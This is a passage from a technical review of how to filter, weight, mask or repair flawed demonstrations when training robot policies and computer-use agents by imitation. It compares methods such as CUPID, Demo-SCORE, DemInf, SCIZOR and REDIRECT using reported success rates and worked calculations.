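The test on the can task used robomimic's paired set, which contains 100 successes and 100 deliberate tosses. Ten successful demonstrations served as the validation set, and the filter kept 100 demonstrations. Successes supplied 99.4% of the steps in the kept demonstrations, compared with 55.4% in the full set. Lee and colleagues call this percentage curation accuracy. A policy trained on the kept demonstrations succeeded 99.2% of the time.

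The best baseline, Flow Retrieval, led to a 76.0% success rate. It selects training data whose motion in the camera image resembles that of the validation demonstrations. A related baseline, Behavior Retrieval, compares states and actions instead.

Successful and failed demonstrations approach the can in the same way, so Lee and colleagues cut the approach out of the validation demonstrations for their own method. They kept it for the baselines, which performed poorly without it. The cut makes the result on the can task harder to reproduce on an unfamiliar dataset, because a practitioner must first find out where the failures begin.

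The failures in the banana test were less clear-cut. The training set contained 100 recordings of a real robot arm, 60 of them successful and 40 with a badly placed or badly angled grasp. The policy was GR00T N1, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. With ten validation successes and 60 recordings to select, curation accuracy was 83.6%, or about 50 good recordings and 10 failed ones if they are of similar length. Despite the remaining failures, the resulting policy succeeded 86.7% of the time, against 56.7% with Behavior Retrieval, the best baseline. These are averages over only three training runs.

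For the banana task, Lee and colleagues also tested which parts of the network they needed gradients from. Curation accuracy was 83.6% with gradients from only the layers that produce actions, and 82.1% with gradients from all layers. This result is useful for models with billions of parameters, where storing a full gradient for every step is impractical.

The score measures relevance to the validation set as well as quality. In another experiment, the training set had 80 sound demonstrations with a peach, a mango, a snack and a pack of gum, while the validation demonstrations showed a banana. The policy trained on the top-scoring half picked up and placed the banana 93.3% of the time. Scoring by relevance is risky when the validation set is narrow, because a good demonstration of an unusual approach may not resemble anything in it.

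Accidental failures proved much harder to find. Lee and colleagues took 200 pen and pencil demonstrations from DROID, 133 successful and 67 failed, and used 20 more successes for validation. The recordings differ in their surroundings, object positions and camera angles. The method beat both retrieval baselines, but judging by the chart in *Quality over Quantity*, only about 75% to 80% of the demonstrations it selected were successes, compared with about 67% for a random selection. Lee and colleagues did not train a policy on the filtered DROID data, so the effect on performance is unknown.

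Another variant replaces the trusted demonstrations with rollouts, which are the policy's own attempts at the task. Lee and colleagues trained a policy to open a cabinet using 100 successful and 50 failed demonstrations, then ran it 20 times, with five successes and 15 failures. They scored each training demonstration by its similarity to the successful rollouts minus its similarity to the failed ones, weighting each part by the number of rollouts in that group, so failures counted three times as much as successes. A policy trained on the 100 highest-scoring demonstrations did better than one trained on all 150. Someone still has to judge whether each rollout succeeded, but the demonstrations don't need vetting.

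All these comparisons leave out some scores that need less compute, such as trajectory length, which outperformed influence scores on the can task in *Auditing Offline Demonstration Pruning for Online Robot Deployment*.

### Choosing how many to keep

In every test with failed demonstrations, Lee and colleagues set the budget to the true number of successes. That gave the filter information that a practitioner may not have. Their budget sweep on the banana task, with values from *Quality over Quantity*, shows how much the choice matters:

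| Demonstrations kept | Policy success rate | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.7% | ±17.6 |
| 20 | 63.3% | ±17.6 |
| 40 | 60.0% | ±10.0 |
| 60 | 86.7% | ±8.9 |
| All 100 | 36.7% | ±27.3 |

The best result came at a budget of 60, the number of successes in the set. Smaller budgets presumably selected a smaller share of failures, but they also left the policy with fewer examples of different starting positions and grasps. The sweep includes no budget between 60 and 100, so it does not show the effect of keeping 10 or 20 demonstrations too many.

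When the number of successes is unknown, Lee and colleagues keep half the set, which can discard many successful demonstrations. At DROID's overall contamination rate of 17%, a set of 1,000 demonstrations contains 830 successes, so keeping 500 discards at least 330 of them, even if the ranking is perfect.

A hand-labelled sample gives a better starting point. Ten failures in a sample of 100 gave the earlier range of 5% to 18%, which implies a budget between 820 and 950 for a set of 1,000 demonstrations. If the ranking is again perfect, failures make up 14% of the retained data when the budget is 950 but only 820 demonstrations are good. A budget of 820 when 950 are good discards 14% of the good data. Lee and colleagues recommend trying several budgets, but each one requires another training run and enough rollouts to compare the resulting policies.

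### Scoring demonstrations by the policy's results

A low loss on trusted demonstrations does not guarantee success, because small errors compound once the policy is acting on its own. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, therefore estimate each demonstration's influence on the policy's actual success rate. The procedure is as follows:

1. Clone a policy from all the demonstrations.
2. Run it m times, and give each rollout a return R of +1 for success or −1 for failure.
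3. For each pair of a rollout step and a demonstration step, estimate how giving the demonstration step more weight would change the probability of the rollout action.
4. Add up these effects for each rollout, multiply by its return, and average over the rollouts.
5. Remove the k demonstrations with the lowest totals and retrain.

For a demonstration ξ and trajectories of equal length T, the score is

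score(ξ) = (1/m) Σᵢ [R(τᵢ) / T] Σ Σ A((s′, a′), (s, a))

The inner sums cover every step (s′, a′) of rollout τᵢ and every step (s, a) of the demonstration. The term A is the influence of one step on another:

A = −∇ log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ M⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

The formula comes from inserting the expected return, J, into the standard influence function as the performance measure. This requires the gradient of J, which seems to depend on the unknown physics of the task. An identity from reinforcement learning removes the difficulty:

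∇J = E[R(τ) Σ ∇ log π(a′ | s′)]

The right-hand side can be estimated by averaging over rollouts, with no model of how the can or the arm behaves.

A demonstration in which the gripper opens early makes early openings more likely in rollouts. Rollouts with early openings tend to fail, so the demonstration receives a low score. The return applies to the whole rollout, so a failure also lowers the scores of demonstrations that taught the sound approach before the drop. But if nearly all demonstrations contain a similar approach, their scores shift together and the ranking changes little.

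Agia and colleagues found that the ranking settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on two simpler robomimic tasks and after 50 to 100 on a harder two-arm task. They used 25 rollouts on real robots. Computing the scores takes about as much computation as training the policy. *ATHENA* (2026) extends the approach to models as large as π0, a general-purpose robot policy, but still depends on rollouts.

In one real-robot experiment, this score identified problem demonstrations that inspection might have missed. The task was to tuck a box under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations the operator slid the box into place, and in 40 the operator first picked it up and repositioned it. Every sliding demonstration succeeded when it was recorded, but Agia and colleagues then changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the box and always failed.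 CUPID traced those failures to the sliding demonstrations and produced new training sets, and the policy trained on them succeeded 84% to 88% of the time.

The robomimic results are a reason not to filter by default. On the task of fitting a square nut over a rod, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. On the easiest task, lifting a cube, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, so filtering could not improve it. Agia and colleagues leave open how to choose k.

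CUPID assumes that every demonstration succeeded, and its experiments cover clumsy or unreliable successes. Its formula does not need that assumption, and should give a low score to a failed demonstration that causes failed rollouts. The closest test on failed data is Lee and colleagues' banana ablation, where averaging over successful validation steps did worse than taking the maximum. That average closely resembles CUPID's score when all rollouts succeed, but CUPID and Lee and colleagues' method have not been compared directly.

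### Training a classifier on rollouts

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, also use rollouts but do not compute influence. Their method, Demo-SCORE, trains a small neural network to predict whether a state comes from a successful or failed rollout. They then apply this classifier to the demonstrations, reasoning that a demonstration resembling the policy's failures probably shows a strategy the robot cannot reproduce reliably.

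The classifier can easily learn quirks of one particular policy. To limit this, Chen and colleagues save the policy at several points during training and collect rollouts from each version. They train one classifier on each set of rollouts except the last, and keep the classifier that predicts the last set best. If q(s) is its estimated probability of success in state s, a demonstration's score is

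q̄(τ) = (1/T) Σ q(sₜ)

The filter keeps a demonstration if its q̄ exceeds γ, the classifier's average output over the rollout states it was trained on. If the rollouts are similar in length and the policy succeeds in 80% of them, γ will be roughly 0.8, so the filter keeps demonstrations that score higher than an average rollout. Because the threshold adjusts to the data, nobody has to guess how many demonstrations are good. The filter can still discard good demonstrations from a clean set, because some of them may score below γ.

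In simulation, Chen and colleagues mixed human demonstrations of the square-nut task with scripted ones that used less reliable grasps. Demo-SCORE removed 16% to 67% of the set, depending on the mixture, and raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%. Adding the policy's successful rollouts to the training set without removing any demonstrations gave 88.2%. Demo-SCORE still reached 92.0% with only 80 rollouts in total, but fell to 88.5% without the check against a different version of the policy. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, it raised success rates by 15 to 40 percentage points.

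Chen and colleagues assume that someone has already removed the failed demonstrations, so Demo-SCORE is best seen as a second pass that removes successful demonstrations the robot cannot repeat. It also needs a policy that succeeds at least sometimes, so that its classifier has examples of success. In Agia and colleagues' box experiment, the original policy never succeeded, so the classifier had no such examples.

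A classifier of states can also associate failure with a feature that coincides with it but doesn't cause it. In another of Agia and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either straight out or upwards if another book lay on top. Most of the demonstrations with a white background showed the straight pull, so the policy tended to pull straight whenever the background was white, even with a book on top. Demo-SCORE appeared to associate failure with the stacked book, because its presence distinguished the failed rollouts. CUPID traced the failures to straight pulls recorded against a white background, and filtering the demonstrations with CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84%.

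### Scoring by predictability

Mutual-information scoring needs neither rollouts nor trusted demonstrations. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, start from the idea that good data makes the action easy to predict from the state. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For states S and actions A, it is

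I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the entropy, or variety, of the actions across the whole set, and H(A | S) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the state is known. A high score requires actions that vary overall but are consistent in any given state. Without H(A), a robot that always did the same thing would receive the best possible score.

Estimating these quantities from a few hundred demonstrations is difficult. The method, DemInf, first compresses states and short sequences of actions into a few numbers each. For each recorded pair i, it finds the distance to the k-th most similar pair, where both state and action have to be close. It then counts how many states, n_s, and how many actions, n_a, lie within that distance when considered separately. Apart from constants, the pair's contribution is

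−ψ(n_s + 1) − ψ(n_a + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, which for large numbers is close to the logarithm. Suppose k is 5. If operators act consistently in a state, five similar pairs lie close by, and the distance might take in only 6 states and 40 actions. The contribution is then −5.6. If they act inconsistently, the search has to reach further and might take in 60 states and 150 actions, which gives −9.1. DemInf averages the contributions over each trajectory and discards the trajectories with the lowest averages.

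On the can task with several operators of differing skill, filtering with DemInf improved the success rate by more than 10 percentage points over training on all the demonstrations. Hejna and colleagues also recorded two real-robot datasets in which half the demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes, such as dropping an object, taking a long detour or moving jerkily. On the task of loading a dish rack, DemInf ranked the demonstrations as well as human quality labels did. On the harder task of putting a pen in a cup, a policy trained on all the data did slightly better than one trained on the filtered half, probably because the filtered half had too few examples.

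The score does not measure whether a demonstration succeeded. A robot that stands still is highly predictable, so long pauses can raise a demonstration's average score. Hejna and colleagues therefore advise removing pauses and failed demonstrations before scoring. Systematic operator errors are also very predictable, so the resulting failures can score higher than successful demonstrations by people who vary their approach.

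## Deciding what to cut and testing whether the cut helped

A filter can find most of the faulty demonstrations and still not improve the policy, because it may miss the most harmful faults or discard good demonstrations that the policy needed. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) therefore measured fault detection and policy success separately for seven metrics on the same data.

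### Seven metrics and two kinds of fault

The task was a simple simulated pick-and-place, which a scripted controller solved almost every time. Bedi corrupted 40% of the controller's demonstrations and computed the metrics without the labels. In one version the faults were subtle, such as shaky actions, a tremor or a recording that stopped halfway. In the other, the gripper opened and dropped the object while the arm was carrying it.

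Bedi's measure of detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a metric scores a random clean demonstration above a random faulty one, counting ties as half:

AUROC = P(clean score > faulty score) + ½ P(clean score = faulty score)

A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Anything below 0.5 means the metric tends to rank faulty demonstrations above good ones.

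To measure the benefit of each metric, Bedi cloned a policy from the 150 demonstrations it scored highest and ran the policy 50 times. Using 150 for every metric ensures that none does better merely because it keeps more data. The results are averages over three repeats with different random seeds.

| Demonstrations chosen by | AUROC, subtle faults | Policy success | AUROC, early release | Policy success |
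|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels (oracle) | – | 72.0% | – | 62.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.87 | Not reported | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Trajectory alignment | 0.53 | Not reported | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 71.3% | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Length | 0.63 | 56.7% | 0.50 | 38.7% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 70.0% | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| Entropy | 0.00 | 41.3% | 0.47 | 30.7% |
| Ensemble | 0.00 | 56.0% | 0.29 | 32.0% |
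| No filter | – | 55.3% | – | 36.0% |

Two of the seven methods use the recorded states. Nearest neighbours penalises demonstrations that lie far from all others, and trajectory alignment penalises those that deviate from the set's average behaviour. The other five use only the actions or the movement those actions produce. An isolation forest, for example, splits the data at random and treats demonstrations that end up alone after few splits as outliers.

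On subtle faults, the isolation forest was an excellent detector, and its policy nearly matched the oracle. Entropy, here the spread of the actions, ranked the demonstrations exactly backwards because it gives varied actions higher scores, and shaking adds variety. The success rates for subtle faults are less reliable than the AUROCs, because some varied by as much as 20 percentage points between seeds. Smoothness failed to detect these faults, yet its policy succeeded 70.0% of the time, which may be luck.

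Early release did more damage and was harder to fix. Filtering by nearest neighbours recovered 12.0 of the 26.7 points between no filter and the oracle, or 45% (Bedi puts it at a third). Trajectory alignment also detected faulty demonstrations fairly well, but the policy trained on its selection was barely better than the unfiltered one. Smoothness ranked the faulty demonstration higher in about three pairs out of four, and its filter produced the policy with the lowest success rate, although the shortfall is within the variation between seeds.

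Action-only metrics miss an early release because every successful demonstration also contains a release. Opening the gripper is correct above the target but wrong halfway there, and only the states show the difference, because the commands don't record where the object is. Releasing the object early hardly changes the average or spread of the actions, and the arm can move just as smoothly with an empty gripper.

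Bedi acknowledges that this blind spot is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the two kinds of fault were chosen so that one appears in the actions and the other in the states. The simulator is also simple and lacks realistic contact physics, and real operators' accidents vary far more than the one injected release. The audit is good evidence that how well a metric detects faults may not match how much it helps to cut the demonstrations it flags, but the audit's ranking of the metrics may not hold in other settings.

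### A good detector with a poor policy

In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) repeated the early-release test in LIBERO, a robot benchmark with realistic contact physics. The set had 16 clean demonstrations and 64 faulty ones, and each metric kept 60 of the 80. A new metric, the time at which the gripper first opened, was the best detector with an AUROC of 0.80, but the policy trained on the demonstrations it kept succeeded only 13.3% of the time. Trajectory alignment had an AUROC of 0.64 and led to a success rate of 90.0%, close to the oracle's 93.3%. Without a filter, the success rate was 3.3%.

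The study does not explain these success rates. With only 16 clean demonstrations, any selection of 60 includes at least 44 faulty ones, so even a perfect ranking would only lower the share of faulty trajectories from 80% to 73%. Removing at most 20 faulty demonstrations would not normally raise a policy's success rate from 3.3% to 90.0%. Trajectory alignment also compared each demonstration with the average of known clean ones, so a practitioner would have to supply demonstrations already known to be clean.

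The study's warning about episode length is better supported. Successful demonstrations ended after about 325 steps, while faulty ones ran to the limit of 500 because the arm never completed the task. Length alone separated the two groups perfectly, and so did the isolation forest. When Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, the isolation forest's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.44. Length can be a useful clue in a real dataset, but whether failures are longer or shorter depends on how people record. If operators stop as soon as they drop the can, the failed demonstrations will be the shorter ones.

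Bedi's *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* tested scoring each phase of a task with whichever metric works best there, which seems sensible because an early release affects only one phase. It compared this approach with using one metric for the whole trajectory and with applying one metric separately to every phase, using five seeds on each of three LIBERO tasks.

| Policy success | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
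|---|---|---|---|
| One metric, whole trajectory | 92.0% | 58.0% | 30.7% |
| One metric, every phase | 91.3% | 83.3% | 48.0% |
| Best metric for each phase | 86.0% | 78.0% | 22.7% |

Choosing demonstrations by phase was never the best-performing method. Bedi attributes this to dilution, because the method averages a demonstration's rank over four phases and only one contains the fault. For example, a clean demonstration that ranks at 0.9 in the lifting phase and 0.4 in the other three, where 1 is best, averages 0.53. A demonstration with a faulty lift that ranks at 0.1 in that phase and 0.7 in the others averages 0.55, so the filter ranks it higher.

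The differences between individual strategies are uncertain. On task 2, the whole-trajectory metric gave success rates of 90%, 3%, 0%, 97% and 100% on the five seeds. The published choices of metric for tasks 1 and 2 agree in three of the four phases, although Bedi concludes that the best metric for a phase never carries over from one task to another.

### A ten-second score, tested with older adults

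Some metrics are so fast to compute that a practitioner may be tempted to skip testing the resulting policy. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, rank a few hundred demonstrations in about ten seconds, compared with five hours for DemInf and six for CUPID. They use a Fourier transform to break the path of the robot's hand into slow and fast oscillations, then add up the power at all frequencies. The filter discards the demonstrations with the highest totals, on the reasoning that jerky corrections add high-frequency power.

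The formula does not quite do this. Let x(t) be the hand's position at step t of T, and X(k) its Fourier transform at frequency k. By Parseval's theorem, a standard identity, the total power is

W = Σₖ |X(k)|² = T Σₜ |x(t)|²

The right-hand side does not depend on the order of the positions, so scrambling the recording would not change the score. As written, W depends on the demonstration's length and on how far the hand stays from the origin of the coordinate system. With the same average squared distance, a 304-step demonstration of the can task scores 6.9 times as high as a 116-step one. Some definitions of power divide by T, but the total still grows with length.

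Favoring short demonstrations may still be a good way to filter when clumsy operators take longer. Sojib and colleagues tested their filter on Layman2, in which 15 non-experts performed the can and square-nut tasks with much trial and error. On the can task, with object positions as input, discarding the worst-scoring half of the demonstrations raised the policy's success rate from 31% to 86%. DemInf reached 78%, and selection by human quality grades, the study's "oracle", reached 71%. A filter can beat such an oracle if the grades do not reflect which demonstrations help the policy.

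Filtering with CUPID did worse than not filtering, averaging 53% against 58% across eight combinations of dataset, task and input. Agia and colleagues, who developed CUPID, had found that intuitive quality measures sometimes did worse than choosing demonstrations at random. None of the scores in these comparisons is safe to use on a new dataset without testing it there.

Sojib and colleagues also asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a robot arm to open a microwave. Each person recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations, which the researchers used to fine-tune a separate copy of π0.5, a general-purpose robot model. Keeping the best-scoring 60% of the demonstrations raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%, while DemInf raised it to 27%. All five policies improved, but each was tested 20 times, so the fifth participant's gain from 10% to 15% was one extra success.

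Sojib and colleagues accept that their filter can miss smooth failures, such as an operator moving confidently to the wrong bin. They argue that erratic movement does more harm than these failures in data from non-experts. That is plausible for their recordings, but a set with many quick, smooth failures would need a different filter.

Their policy tests also lack a control that removes the same number of demonstrations at random, so it is hard to tell whether a gain came from the choice of demonstrations or from training on fewer of them. The minimum test is therefore to train one policy on all the data, one on the filtered data and one on a random subset the same size as the filtered set. Each needs several seeds and enough attempts to tell the success rates apart.

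### Whole trajectories, segments or single steps

Suppose an operator slips on 1% of steps, independently, and each demonstration has 100 steps. Then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of demonstrations contain at least one slip. In a set of 100 demonstrations, a filter that discards every trajectory with a slip removes about 6,340 of the 10,000 steps to eliminate about 100 bad ones.

In general, if the slip rate per step is p and the filter removes blocks of L steps, it discards a share of 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. At a slip rate of 1%, the cost is as follows:

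| Unit of removal | Share of data discarded |
|---|---|
| Single step | 1.0% |
| 10-step segment | 9.6% |
| 50-step segment | 39.5% |
| Whole 100-step trajectory | 63.4% |

Real slips tend to cluster, so removing the affected trajectories discards less data. If all 100 slips fell in 20 demonstrations by a tired operator, discarding those demonstrations would remove 20% of the data.

Cutting individual steps instead of whole trajectories also makes false alarms much less harmful. Suppose a detector catches 90% of slips and wrongly flags 2% of good steps. It then flags 2.9% of all steps. Two thirds of those are good, but losing so few hardly matters. If one flagged step is enough to discard a trajectory, the same detector discards about 95% of the set.

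The learning method limits how small a cut can be. Many robot policies predict a chunk of future actions, and if a chunk has 50 actions, a slip in any of them makes part of the target wrong. Dropping every affected chunk discards as much data as removing 50-step segments. The alternative is to exclude the slip from the loss and keep the other 49 actions.

Selecting smaller units can produce a worse policy, as in Lee and colleagues' ablation, where selecting single steps did worse than selecting trajectories. A short segment also provides less evidence of its quality, and a detector limited to the steps around a drop may miss the bad grasp that caused it.

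### Leaving misclicks out of the loss

Models that operate computers usually receive the history of the task, including their own earlier actions. Their developers can therefore leave a misclick in the input while excluding it from the targets. He, Chawla and colleagues (2025), in *WebSTAR*, use the standard loss with a mask mₙ for each step:

L(θ) = −Σₙ mₙ log π(aₙ | instruction, history up to step n; θ)

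The mask mₙ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. If the user opens the wrong menu at step 7 and closes it at step 8, the mask removes the loss on step 7. The wrong menu is still in the model's input at step 8, so the model learns to close it. If we deleted step 7 from the record instead, step 8 would make no sense.

In *OpenCUA*, Wang and colleagues applied this idea to human recordings by ignoring the steps that their language model flagged as wrong. For each remaining step, the language model described what changed on the screen. A second model used these descriptions to write the reasoning for the step, including any correction of an earlier mistake. Adding this reflective reasoning raised one model's success rate on OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, from 11.5% to 15.3%. Wang and colleagues did not test excluding wrong steps on its own, so its share of the gain is unknown.

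*WebSTAR* has the more direct test, but its recordings come from an AI agent. It first kept only the trajectories that a language model judged successful, and a second model then scored every step from 0 to 10. Training on all 97,000 steps gave an average success rate of 29.9% on ten websites, while training on only the 46,000 that scored above 5 gave 39.6%.

The improvement may be smaller for human recordings. The scoring model gave a step a lower score if it could find a more effective one, so many of the rejected steps were probably inefficient rather than wrong. Skilled people should take fewer inefficient steps than the agent did.

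Errors are easier to find with programming agents, because the computer often reports them. *SWE-Lego* (2026) uses a simple text search to find error messages and masks the responses that caused them, which improved performance by more than two percentage points. The search exempts errors from running tests or reproducing a bug, since programmers often cause those on purpose. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) describes the same kind of mask for agents that analyse satellite images, and keeps the error message and the recovery in the training data. A misclick rarely triggers an error message, so finding errors in human desktop recordings requires comparing screenshots or having a person check them.

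Masking also makes failed trajectories usable. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) uses automatic judges to remove incorrect steps from both successful and failed attempts, then trains on the correct steps. It also sets the share of those steps in which the agent notices and responds to a problem, which keeps routine steps from crowding out the corrections.

### Finding the bad stretch in a robot recording

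Robot recordings seldom label mistakes, but mistakes usually delay the task. *SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a network to estimate the time between two camera images from the same demonstration. If the images are 2 seconds apart but show what looks like 0.5 seconds of normal progress, that stretch has a delay of 1.5 seconds. Each step's delay is the average for the stretches that include it, plus a share of earlier delays that shrinks the further back they are. The step's final score gives equal weight to this delay and the trajectory's average, so a step from a slow demonstration can be cut with a smaller delay of its own. A separate filter removes near-duplicates.

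On robomimic's can and square-nut tasks, SCIZOR deleted about 30% of the data and raised the average success rate by 5.4 percentage points. It did not outperform DemInf, which removes whole trajectories. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, where quality differs mainly between operators. On real-robot recordings that mixed a policy's actions with human corrections, SCIZOR beat DemInf by 19.2 points. The success rate on that set was 64.2% when SCIZOR removed only slow steps and 79.6% when it also removed duplicates, so much of its advantage came from removing duplicates rather than mistakes.

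*WARP-RM* (Yu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) also measures progress, but trains its model to estimate how fast the task is advancing by playing successful demonstrations at different speeds and in reverse. A speed of 1 is the normal pace of the reference demonstrations, 0 is a standstill, and a negative value means the task is going backwards, as when the robot drops a shirt it was folding. On 452 demonstrations with independently marked mistakes, the estimated speed separated mistaken frames from productive ones with an AUROC of 0.83.

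Yu and colleagues also ran a comparison that holds the amount of data constant. Their simulated robot had 60 seconds to put six bottles in a bin, and each filter kept 31.5% of the data:

| Filter | Unit of removal | Bottles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| WARP | Short chunk of actions | 290 |
| DemInf | Trajectory | 271 |
| SCIZOR | Short chunk of actions | 270 |
| None | – | 237 |
| Random | – | 230 |

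Cutting data at random did not help, so the gains came from choosing which data to cut. SCIZOR and DemInf performed about equally well although they remove different units, which suggests that the quality of the score matters at least as much as the size of the cut.

All the shirt demonstrations succeeded, so these experiments concern clumsiness more than failure. Cutting only chunks with no progress or backward progress kept 97% of the data, and the policy folded 3 of 20 shirts. Cutting every chunk slower than the normal pace kept 34%, and the policy folded 16 of 20 when the remaining chunks had equal weight. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing slow work rather than obvious mistakes. A progress score can also miss a quick, confident mistake, and may penalise waiting that a task requires.

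### Replacing the bad stretch

Removing a wrong action leaves the policy without an example of what to do in that state. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REDIRECT*, instead substitute actions from a good demonstration. Someone has to label each demonstration as good or flawed, but nobody has to mark where the flaw begins. The procedure is as follows:

1. Find the moments in a flawed demonstration where the robot starts to move or reverses direction.
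2. For each one, find the four most similar moments in good demonstrations, using the robot's motion and the camera image.
3. Compare the actions that follow, allowing for the normal variation between good demonstrations.
4. Take the moment with the largest jump in disagreement as the start of the flaw.
5. Around that moment, keep the flawed demonstration's observations but replace its actions with a continuous stretch from one good demonstration.
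6. Fine-tune the existing policy on a mixture of these corrected examples and the good demonstrations.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks, each with 100 good demonstrations and 30 with an injected positioning error. The original policies succeeded 68.2% of the time on average. The repair raised the average to 90.3% using 1% of the training computation, while fine-tuning on the good demonstrations with the same amount of computation gave 73.7%. Retraining from scratch on only the good demonstrations gave 93.1%, so it was still slightly better than the repair when enough computation was available.

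The estimated start of the flaw was within five frames of the true start in 74.4% of cases. When Zhang and colleagues chose the stretch at random, the success rate was 81.3%, so finding the right place accounts for part of the gain. Fine-tuning on the corrected examples without any good demonstrations reduced the success rate to 39.0%.

On a real robot arm that had to insert one cup into another, REDIRECT's repair raised one policy's successes from 5 to 18 out of 20. REDIRECT corrects only the largest flaw in each demonstration and relies on the good demonstrations including a comparable situation. If an accident leaves the object somewhere unusual, there may be no suitable actions to copy.

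### What is lost when recoveries are cut

Losing the examples of recovery can cancel out the benefit of removing slips. Consider a policy that slips on 1% of steps in a 100-step task and recovers from each slip with probability r. If any slip it does not recover from ruins the attempt, its success rate is

[1 − 0.01 × (1 − r)]¹⁰⁰

This comes to 37% when the policy never recovers, 61% when it recovers half the time and 90% when it recovers nine times in ten. A filter that halves the slip rate but removes all the recoveries also gives 61%, so it is no better than leaving the slips in and learning to correct half of them.

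Fluent demonstrations can be poor training data even when they contain no mistakes. *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher* (2026) compares fluent demonstrations of tasks such as insertion and stacking with deliberate ones, in which the operator slows down near the point of alignment. The success rate was 50.0% with the fluent set and 64.4% with the deliberate set. The gain came more from covering additional states from which the robot has to recover than from giving existing frames more weight. Increasing the weight of the remaining steps is therefore unlikely to make up for recoveries that a filter has removed.

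*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports a similar comparison for computer use. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on 8,577 trajectories in which an agent recovers from an error, and another on the same amount of text from successful trajectories in the same workflows. Training on the recoveries brought much larger gains. It improved the model's recognition of errors by 13.4 to 16.5 percentage points, but full recovery remained difficult when the model took over long after the mistake.

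Progress-based filters can remove recoveries because a recovery often looks like poor progress. After a bad grasp, the operator has to open the gripper, back away and approach again more slowly. WARP's usual cut-off removes everything below the normal pace, and Yu and colleagues state that their tests do not establish whether useful recoveries survive. SCIZOR carries forward a fading share of earlier delays, so the first steps of a recovery are partly penalized for the fumble before it. Before training on the filtered set, a practitioner can replay a few dozen of the removed stretches and restore any that show the operator correcting a mistake.

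## Weighting demonstrations by confidence

A filter gives each step a weight of 1 or 0. Weighting allows values in between, so a step that looks odd but is probably sound, such as the start of a recovery, still has some influence on the policy. The cloning loss becomes

L(θ) = −Σᵢ wᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

The obvious choice for the weight wᵢ is the step's confidence score.

Suppose operators passed through one state 12 times, taking the right action 8 times and a wrong one 4 times. If each right action scores 0.9 and each wrong one 0.2, their total weights are 7.2 and 0.8, so weighting reduces the wrong actions' share of the total weight from 33% to 10%. A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would remove all four wrong actions, so weighting is the worse choice when the scores separate the two groups cleanly. Weighting is more useful when the scores overlap, because a correct action that scores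 0.45 keeps nearly half its influence, whereas the filter would discard it.

The effect on local contamination, c, follows the same rule as for filters:

c′ / (1 − c′) = c / (1 − c) × w_F / w_S

Here w_F and w_S are the average weights of the failed and good steps in that state. Near the bin's edge in the earlier example, 10 visits ended with a dropped can and 2 did not. Scores of 0.2 for the failed steps and 0.9 for the good ones would lower the failed steps' share of the weight from 83% to only 53%, and a policy that always takes the most heavily weighted action would still drop the can.

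### Recovering the good distribution

The standard derivation of the weight comes from Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*. Let x stand for a step, meaning a state and the action taken in it, and let α be the share of steps that come from good behaviour. In terms of the contamination rate counted in steps, α = 1 − ε. The recorded steps then follow a mixture:

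p(x) = α p_good(x) + (1 − α) p_bad(x)

Let r(x) be the probability that step x is good. By Bayes' rule, r(x) = α p_good(x) / p(x), which rearranges to

p_good(x) = [r(x) / α] p(x)

Averaging any loss over the contaminated set with weights r(x)/α therefore gives the same expected result as averaging it over clean data. The weights have a mean of 1 because the mean of r(x) is α. Dividing by α changes nothing in behaviour cloning, since it scales every weight equally, but it matters in adversarial imitation, where the loss weighs the demonstrations against the policy's own attempts.

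The derivation requires the true r(x), so it doesn't conflict with the 10% left over in the example. If opening the gripper in mid-air is never right, its true score is 0, and the example's 0.2 is an overestimate. With true scores of 1 and 0, the weighting would have removed the wrong actions completely.

### 2IWIL: predict the missing scores, then imitate

Wu and colleagues argue that scoring is cheaper than demonstrating, because a basketball fan can judge a move without being able to make it. Even so, nobody wants to score every step of a large dataset. Their first algorithm, two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL), needs scores for only some of the steps:

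1. Estimate α as the average of the available scores.
2. Train a classifier, g, on the scored and unscored steps together.
3. Use the classifier to predict a score for each unscored step.
4. Run generative adversarial imitation with a weight of r(x)/α on each demonstrated step.

In the second step, a recorded step with score r counts as a good example with weight r and as a bad example with weight 1 − r. If ℓ is the logistic loss, the step contributes

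r ℓ(g(x)) + (1 − r) ℓ(−g(x)) = r [ℓ(g(x)) − ℓ(−g(x))] + ℓ(−g(x))

The last term does not contain r, so the algorithm can average it over the unscored steps as well, which makes the estimate less noisy. The predicted score is 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x))).

The fourth step changes one term in Ho and Ermon's objective. As before, D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the policy:

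E_policy[log D(x)] + E_demo[(r(x)/α) log(1 − D(x))]

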